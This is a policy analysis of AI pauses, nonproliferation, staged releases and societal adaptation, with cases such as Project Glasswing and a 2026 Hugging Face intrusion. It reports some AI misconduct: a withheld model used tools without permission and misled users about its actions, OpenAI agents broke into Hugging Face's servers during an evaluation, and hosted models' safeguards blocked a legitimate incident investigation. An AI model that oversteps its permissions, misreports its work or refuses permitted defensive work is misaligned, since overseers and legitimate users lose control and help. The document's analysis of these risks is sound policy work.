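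OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). The model had tried to use tools without permission and was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Origo adds that OpenAI may use the same base to train later models. Keeping the model from customers may well have prevented some harm, but OpenAI still has the weights and the know-how.

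Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. On 30 November it announced a longer delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. No incident prompted the decision. Smaller research projects are continuing, and chief executive Dario Amodei admits that this will make up for some of the lost time.

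Rivals do not appear to have stopped when OpenAI did. By late November, Moonshot and Anthropic had both released new models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in early November, with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, according to a headline from the Chinese business site Yicai. In Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause did real damage to its competitive position. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and it helps OpenAI argue that the whole industry should accept common safety rules.

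It is too early to see the effect of Anthropic's delay, but a rough calculation gives its scale. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, close to the lags testers measured in 2026. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of such a lead. Followers might also slow down a little, because those that learn from a leader's answers would have no newer model to copy. They could still improve until they reached the level where the leader stopped.

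Amodei concludes that only a law can make all the companies comply. He proposes that for the first 60 to 90 days, developers should not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that they would measure intelligence by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Even if the laboratories agreed on one method, a small difference in predicting text can correspond to a large difference in what models can do, as in the Meek Models argument.

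If companies agreed among themselves to slow down, antitrust authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Critics also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. A slowdown could help their finances too, since each new model costs far more than the last, and Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. Amodei leaves the exact thresholds to regulators, which partly answers the critics' suspicion but doesn't settle whether smaller developers would have to comply.

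### Would states comply?

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion article, argues that an AI treaty would fail because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has a poor record. Five countries had nuclear weapons when that treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American security guarantees, more than the treaty, with keeping allies such as South Korea and Japan from building bombs. It also argues that no sensible leader would give up advanced defences for a promise, since Chinese hackers have already used open-weight hacking tools against Taiwanese government websites.

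Four new nuclear powers in over half a century is arguably a good result, given that President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb. This suggests that a treaty can slow the spread of a technology among willing states but does little to stop determined ones. A halt on AI would have to do better, since a single country outside it could train a model that others then copy. Scher and colleagues expect that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

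The point about hacking tools is a good reason to prepare defences, but it isn't an argument against limiting stronger models, since the treaty would let defenders keep the models they already have. The article is more persuasive about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new AI computing capacity in the United States. A ban in one country would give foreign developers time to catch up without limiting what they could then build.

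Barnett answers doubts about inspection mainly by citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This is a good precedent for inspecting data centres, since inspectors can count both missiles and chips. It offers little help in checking whether model weights have been deleted or whether forbidden research is taking place. The inspections also depended on political relations, and Russia suspended its participation in the last of these treaties in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Barnett accepts that world leaders are unlikely to agree to such inspections for AI today, but thinks they might if they saw no other way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

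A country could also comply for years and then break the agreement. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours and one a hundred times larger in five weeks. Other states would have to notice and respond within that time, first with sanctions and in the extreme case with military force. Scher and colleagues admit that letting the chips exist leaves little warning, but accept this so that people can keep using AI.

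Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, a worldwide stop to the production of AI chips. Rivals could verify it from satellite images and electricity use, without learning what anyone was computing. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if it came early enough. The stock of chips has grown rapidly since they proposed it in 2025, and stopping production would by itself leave those chips in use.

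### The costs of a halt

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their own plan. Society would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors who had counted on further progress would lose money. Existing models would remain available and people would keep finding better ways to use them, so some of the benefits would still arrive. But nobody can say which medical or scientific advances a pause of several decades would prevent, and later safety research could not compensate the people who died for lack of them.

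Sixteen chips fit in two ordinary servers, so the inspections would also cover many universities and mid-sized companies that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Governments could misuse the power to monitor computers and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is unlikely or far off would be accepting broad surveillance now to prevent a danger that may never arrive.

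They reject waiting for clearer evidence because a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, and because they expect chips to spread further in the meantime. They think a shorter pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve the safety problems.

### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They gave separate estimates for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments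 carry on as before and one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts seem to have thought that moderate measures would help a good deal but still leave a serious danger. But their estimates are personal judgements and probably somewhat too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than successful forecasters do. The threshold for a "catastrophe" is also lower than the word suggests, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count.

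The study doesn't show whether containment works. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would be effective or feasible, and they defined "pragmatic" efforts so loosely that each expert may have imagined a different set. We therefore can't infer from the 12% that remains for dangerous capabilities whether experts expected models to leak, followers to catch up, or governments to do too little. The figure also doesn't measure the risk under a halt, since few people would describe a halt as pragmatic.

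The surveyed experts gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and relatively little to infrastructure providers. A halt would depend heavily on the companies that own the chips. But the survey grouped suppliers of data and computing power together, so the low rating may not reflect what the experts thought of data centres.

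## Policy analysis: withholding, delayed release and preparation

A developer that has trained a dangerous model must still decide who can use it and when. The developer can keep the weights private, give selected defenders early access, or publish the weights. Other people can use any delay to prepare for attackers who have an equivalent model. Researchers disagree about how long such a delay can last and whether it holds back attackers more than defenders.

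### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Toner argues against the plan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think great powers can deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter. They therefore want governments to limit what terrorists can obtain, just as governments restrict the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

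Under one set of controls, anyone selling high-end AI chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. The chips could also require a new digital permit at regular intervals and stop working without one. This would improve on ordinary location tracking because a smuggler who disconnected a chip could not use it for long. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working chips in the wrong hands, but not to provide perfect security.

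Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their model weights well enough to keep out a well-funded terrorist group and to stop an employee who wants to leak a model on principle. They deliberately don't ask for security that would keep out the best intelligence agencies. Reaching that level could take years, and they think it would require companies to move to isolated sites and dismiss many foreign researchers. They say that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, so the United States would lose much of the talent it was trying to protect.

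Most of the recommended measures are ordinary: only employees who need the weights should have access to them, companies should be free to run thorough background checks, and governments should warn companies about hackers' methods. A stranger suggestion is that a company could announce that its weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not they do, to make thieves afraid of using them.

Although this standard fits the terrorist threat, terrorists could still get a model indirectly. A state that stole one would probably keep it to itself, but its copy could leak or be stolen in turn. Weight security also protects only the developer's own model. Once another company publishes a comparable one, terrorists can use that and have no reason to steal the developer's.

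Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. States might accept this because an engineered pathogen would threaten all of them. But it may already be late for such an agreement. All 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared scored well above the median expert on SecureBio's test of practical laboratory knowledge. A virologist can do much more than answer test questions, so governments would first have to agree on what counts as expert ability.

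For models that developers offer through a service, the plan combines several imperfect safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests and filtering questions and answers. Virologists and others with a good reason could prove who they are to get fewer restrictions. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume developers partly responsible if their models helped someone cause mass harm.

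Hendrycks and colleagues want nonproliferation to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They concede that it is not a permanent solution.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner thinks each of these controls may have a place and objects only to relying on them indefinitely. In her account, the adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Developers can make the buffer end later by waiting to publish equivalent weights, and better testing and forecasting can make it begin earlier. In 2025 she argued that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

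She suggests several ways to use the time. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems to deal with AI-assisted attacks, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Software companies could build the abilities of the newest models into widely used security products before attackers get similar models. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving disease monitoring. She is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology and offers these ideas as a sketch.

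Toner doesn't promise that this will work. She thinks our chances are poor if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. Even a single threat could cause enormous damage if the buffer is short or infrastructure operators are slow to adapt. She is even more doubtful about AI systems that escape control, because societies have long experience of criminals with better tools but none of machines more capable than people.

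The disagreement with advocates of nonproliferation is smaller than it looks. Toner finds that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. Even that delay would be ambitious, since AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking.

### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton University, are more sceptical of restrictions. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. One invention that made training much cheaper could break that barrier and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor is a fellow at Mozilla, which promotes open models.

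They think a government needs a stronger justification for a restriction if it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard chip export controls as a modest step and accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time. But a serious attempt to keep a capability from everyone would require licences for new models and limits on both open weights and paid access, and they see no obvious point at which such controls would stop growing.

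Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from software security. Researchers have long had automated tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders have made them part of routine testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of the internet were painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, but they say it became safer without limits on who could own a computer.

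The precedent is weaker for the newest models. The older tools mostly find flaws, and an attacker still needs skill to turn a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview can do much of that work too. The precedent is also of little use for biology, where defenders cannot simply install a fix.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and small agencies, and to reward people who report flaws in a wider range of products. They explain that this has hardly happened in the United States because resilience requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of organisations to act together, whereas a president can restrict an AI company almost alone. They would rather repair ordinary policymaking, because governments will also need it for later technologies. That is a good long-term aim, but the repairs could easily take longer than a buffer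 of several months. During that buffer, a restriction may be the only measure a government can carry out.

### Whom a restriction delays

Commey observes that withholding a model delays only those who have no adequate substitute. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. A restriction may therefore delay these defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers.

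Suppose a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year. Its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Ignoring setup time, publishing the weights gives everyone access immediately, which raises that chance to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). Commey uses example rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so publication would add 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

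Publication would have added almost 100 points for opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not look for a substitute. It can help weak defenders catch up with strong attackers, but it can also create many new weak attackers. For hacking, the help to defenders might matter more, because they can use a model to find and fix their own flaws. For biological weapons, the new attackers seem more worrying, since even one success could be a catastrophe and access to a model gives the public little protection.

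Publication can also help adversaries more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2, publication adds 82 points for the adversaries and 22 for the defenders. A developer's claim that withholding is safe, or that openness helps defenders, therefore depends on rates that someone would have to measure.

### How much a head start is worth

A developer can try to help defenders without arming everybody by giving selected defenders the model first. This works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly. Commey gives the chance of this as

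μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the head start in years. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the defenders' chance of winning if there were no public release. The expression in brackets is the chance that one side or the other finishes before that release.

Take defenders who need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries who need three months (λ = 4), and a head start of one year (τ = 1). The chance is

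0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11

Extending the head start would be almost useless, because even with no public release at all the chance could not exceed one in nine.

Now take defenders who need about five months (μ = 2.5), adversaries who need six months (λ = 2), and a head start of six months (τ = 0.5). The chance is

2.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−2.25)) ≈ 0.556 × 0.895 ≈ 0.50

Doubling the head start to a year raises this to only 0.55, but doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 0.69. In this example, a developer would do more good by paying people to write and install fixes than by delaying the public release another six months.

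These rates are illustrative, and the formula simplifies the race. A constant rate of 2 a year gives adversaries a 15% chance of finding a substitute in the first month. That is reasonable for a thief, who might succeed on any day, but too high for someone waiting for an open-weight equivalent, which usually takes several months to appear. The formula therefore probably understates the value of a head start against attackers who wait. It also describes only one typical defender. If that defender has a 0.50 chance of preparing in time, about half of all defenders will still be exposed when the head start ends, and an attacker can choose among them.

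Commey also compares four policies: keeping a model under control, giving defenders a head start before publication, publishing it with removable safeguards, and publishing it with almost no safeguards. Each was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested. Publishing with removable safeguards was best most often, in 44% of cases, followed by the head start in 31%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of values considered for each assumption. Keeping control, for example, was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges, 18% with medium ranges and 32% with wide ones. Assumptions about the everyday benefits of open models affected the ranking at least as much as assumptions about how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Developers can use the calculation to identify what they need to find out, but not to choose a policy.

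### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

The release of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest real example of a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would give the model to a group of organisations including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to secure important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

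Six weeks later, Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a post also titled *Project Glasswing*, the blogger skybrian (2026) quotes a passage on open-source software, where the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Finding flaws had become much easier, but people still had to check each report, notify the software's maintainers, and design and distribute a fix.

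Patching went slowly. According to the website Mostly Serious, Anthropic said in its technical write-up on the model that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. That figure is early, but in June the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, still complained that almost none had been patched. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its claims.

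Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. His claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well within weeks.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, are more positive about the head start. They note that companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used the model to fix flaws before anyone could exploit them, and suggest that a few weeks might have been enough. Both accounts could be right, because μ varies widely between organisations. A company that makes a web browser can write a fix and send it to its users automatically. A few volunteers who receive hundreds of reports about a free program cannot work that fast, and a hospital that uses the program still has to install the fix. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn where the flaw was, which makes late installation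 more dangerous.

Anthropic's partners were mostly large organisations with good security teams. A neglected water utility benefits only if its suppliers fix their products and somebody at the utility updates the equipment. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the public is. A more useful measure would be how many systems have installed the fixes, and how quickly. Commey lists the time from access to working protection among the quantities nobody has yet measured.

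Defenders got a fairly long head start over attackers who depend on open weights, since no open-weight model was publicly known to match Mythos Preview more than seven months after the announcement. Attackers who could steal a model, or who needed only a few simple flaws, may have waited much less or not at all.

Government action made access less predictable. The June order that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models lasted until the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if officials respond to dangerous capabilities with sudden bans, a company that discovers such a capability may hesitate to report it. Officials would then learn of it later and lose the early part of the adaptation buffer, when they could still prepare.

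### Hugging Face and the models that refused

A month after that order, safeguards hindered a defender during a real attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, which OpenAI (2026) described on 21 July as an incident during a model evaluation. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, but its staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a record of more than 17,000 actions.

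Hugging Face first tried to analyse the record with frontier models from commercial providers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the material contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen passwords it referred to, inside the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face did not name them.

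GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it could read logs well enough to replace them in the investigation. Hugging Face needed only a capable model that would accept the data. The company had not chosen to start with a Chinese model, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out. If GLM-5.2 and similar models had not been public, the hosted models' safeguards would have slowed the investigation further without restraining the attacker, whose agents were not subject to those safeguards.

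The case doesn't show that developers should publish their strongest models. The attack came from an internal OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards, and publishing the weights of other models would not have prevented it. No one compared GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that accepted the same data, so GLM-5.2's contribution to the investigation is unknown. Hugging Face also had the chips and the skill to run a large model at short notice, which few victims of an attack would have.

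A company can prepare for this problem cheaply. SC Media quotes Hugging Face advising defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident happens. Commey suggests that a developer could supply such a model under strict conditions to organisations like power companies and national response teams, without making it public.

Another option is an emergency mode for hosted models. The provider would verify an investigator's identity, lift some restrictions for one incident, keep a record that nobody could secretly alter, and review the work afterwards. This resembles the checks on virologists that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and it would leave ordinary safeguards in place for everyone else. But a hacker who stole an investigator's login could misuse the emergency mode, and victims would still have to send sensitive data to the provider.

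### When to publish weights

A developer that wants to publish a model must set a limit on how dangerous it can be. Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter limit for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because the developer cannot ban users or withdraw the model after releasing the weights. One skilled team can also remove the safeguards and post the altered version for people who could not have removed them themselves. Developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what a capable attacker could turn it into.

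Tse and colleagues sort models into three groups. Developers can publish green models with normal precautions, should release yellow models in stages or only to approved users, and should withhold red models. The limits depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable next year if defenders have used the time to prepare.

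Z.ai, which helped write the guide, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. This gave Z.ai a chance to stop if the testers found something alarming. But the guide leaves the overall decision to the developer's judgement and gives no formula for how much preparation offsets a given level of danger, so two developers could follow it carefully and make opposite decisions about the same model.

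Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. They fear that without such tests, a frightened government would ban these models. An American ban could keep companies in the United States from releasing or hosting them, but it would not stop developers in other countries from publishing new ones.

### What works at each stage

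The table compares the main controls at three stages in the spread of one dangerous capability.

| Control | Before anyone else has access | During the lag | After equivalent weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Prevents leaks and many thefts | Keeps a theft from ending the lag early | Protects only newer or better models |
| Limits on access | Let the developer choose its users | Let the developer ban users, but can also block defenders | Affect only people who need a hosting company |
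| Release thresholds | Can prevent publication | Extend the lag if other developers follow them too | Cannot recall the weights |
| Patching | Selected defenders can start | Most valuable, if users install the fixes | Still works, but late installers are exposed |
| DNA synthesis screening | Works whichever model the buyer uses | Same | Same |
| Emergency response | Time to plan and stockpile | Time to rehearse | Limits the damage |

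The first three controls act on the model, so they lose much of their value once the capability has spread. The others act on the things an attacker needs or on the attacker's targets, which stay the same when the model file is copied.

DNA synthesis screening is the clearest example. A company that makes DNA to order compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuses or investigates any match. The laboratory trial of novices suggests that practical work was still a serious obstacle for them in mid-2025, so it makes sense to add a check where a plan requires physical material. But an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen, and a capable model might help design a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble a known one.

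Preparation for biological attacks also has to start much earlier than preparation for hacking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call Mythos Preview an easy case because software companies can fix their code quickly, whereas vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles of equipment take a long time. If a stockpile takes two years to build and open-weight models catch up with closed ones after six months, the government would have to start building it eighteen months before the first dangerous closed model appeared. It would therefore have to act on a forecast and risk wasting some money.

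### Living with a capability that has spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask what society can still do once a dangerous capability is widely available. They divide the path to disaster into harmful use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Avoidance measures make harmful use less likely, defence measures make an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedies limit the damage if it does.

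One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. For avoidance, they suggest international agreements that help police find and prosecute such groups, and better detection of intruders before they do damage. Defence includes using AI to find and fix flaws, and sharing information about attacks between organisations. For remedy, hospitals can keep backup power, cities can practise restarting the electricity grid, and governments can compensate victims. The same division fits biological attacks, where screening DNA orders is avoidance, vaccinating people beforehand is defence, and detecting and treating an outbreak quickly is remedy.

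Modest measures at each stage can together prevent much of the expected damage. If avoidance, defence and remedy each remove a fifth of the damage that would otherwise remain, together they reduce it to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half. But if cheaper models double the number of attempts, the expected damage returns to about its original level. Adaptation therefore has to continue for as long as dangerous capabilities keep spreading.

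Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a repeating cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. The cycle depends on information about attacks. When Hugging Face first disclosed the July intrusion, it did not know which model was responsible, and it considered both a hosted model with its safeguards defeated and an unrestricted open-weight model. The intrusion came from OpenAI's own testing, and if OpenAI had not disclosed this, other companies might have misjudged whom to guard against. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

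Knowing what to do is often not enough. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may leave them less time because companies can release a more dangerous model every few months. Many of the organisations most at risk from AI-assisted attacks also have the least money and the fewest specialists, so Bernardi and colleagues ask governments and charities to pay for much of the adaptation.

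They also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more important decisions to AI systems. Avoidance would mean limiting automation in the most sensitive fields until the systems had proved trustworthy, and defence would mean requiring a person to approve the most serious decisions. As a remedy, they suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies block harmful decisions by companies. That could work if a system merely makes bad decisions, but not if it can prevent people from removing it.
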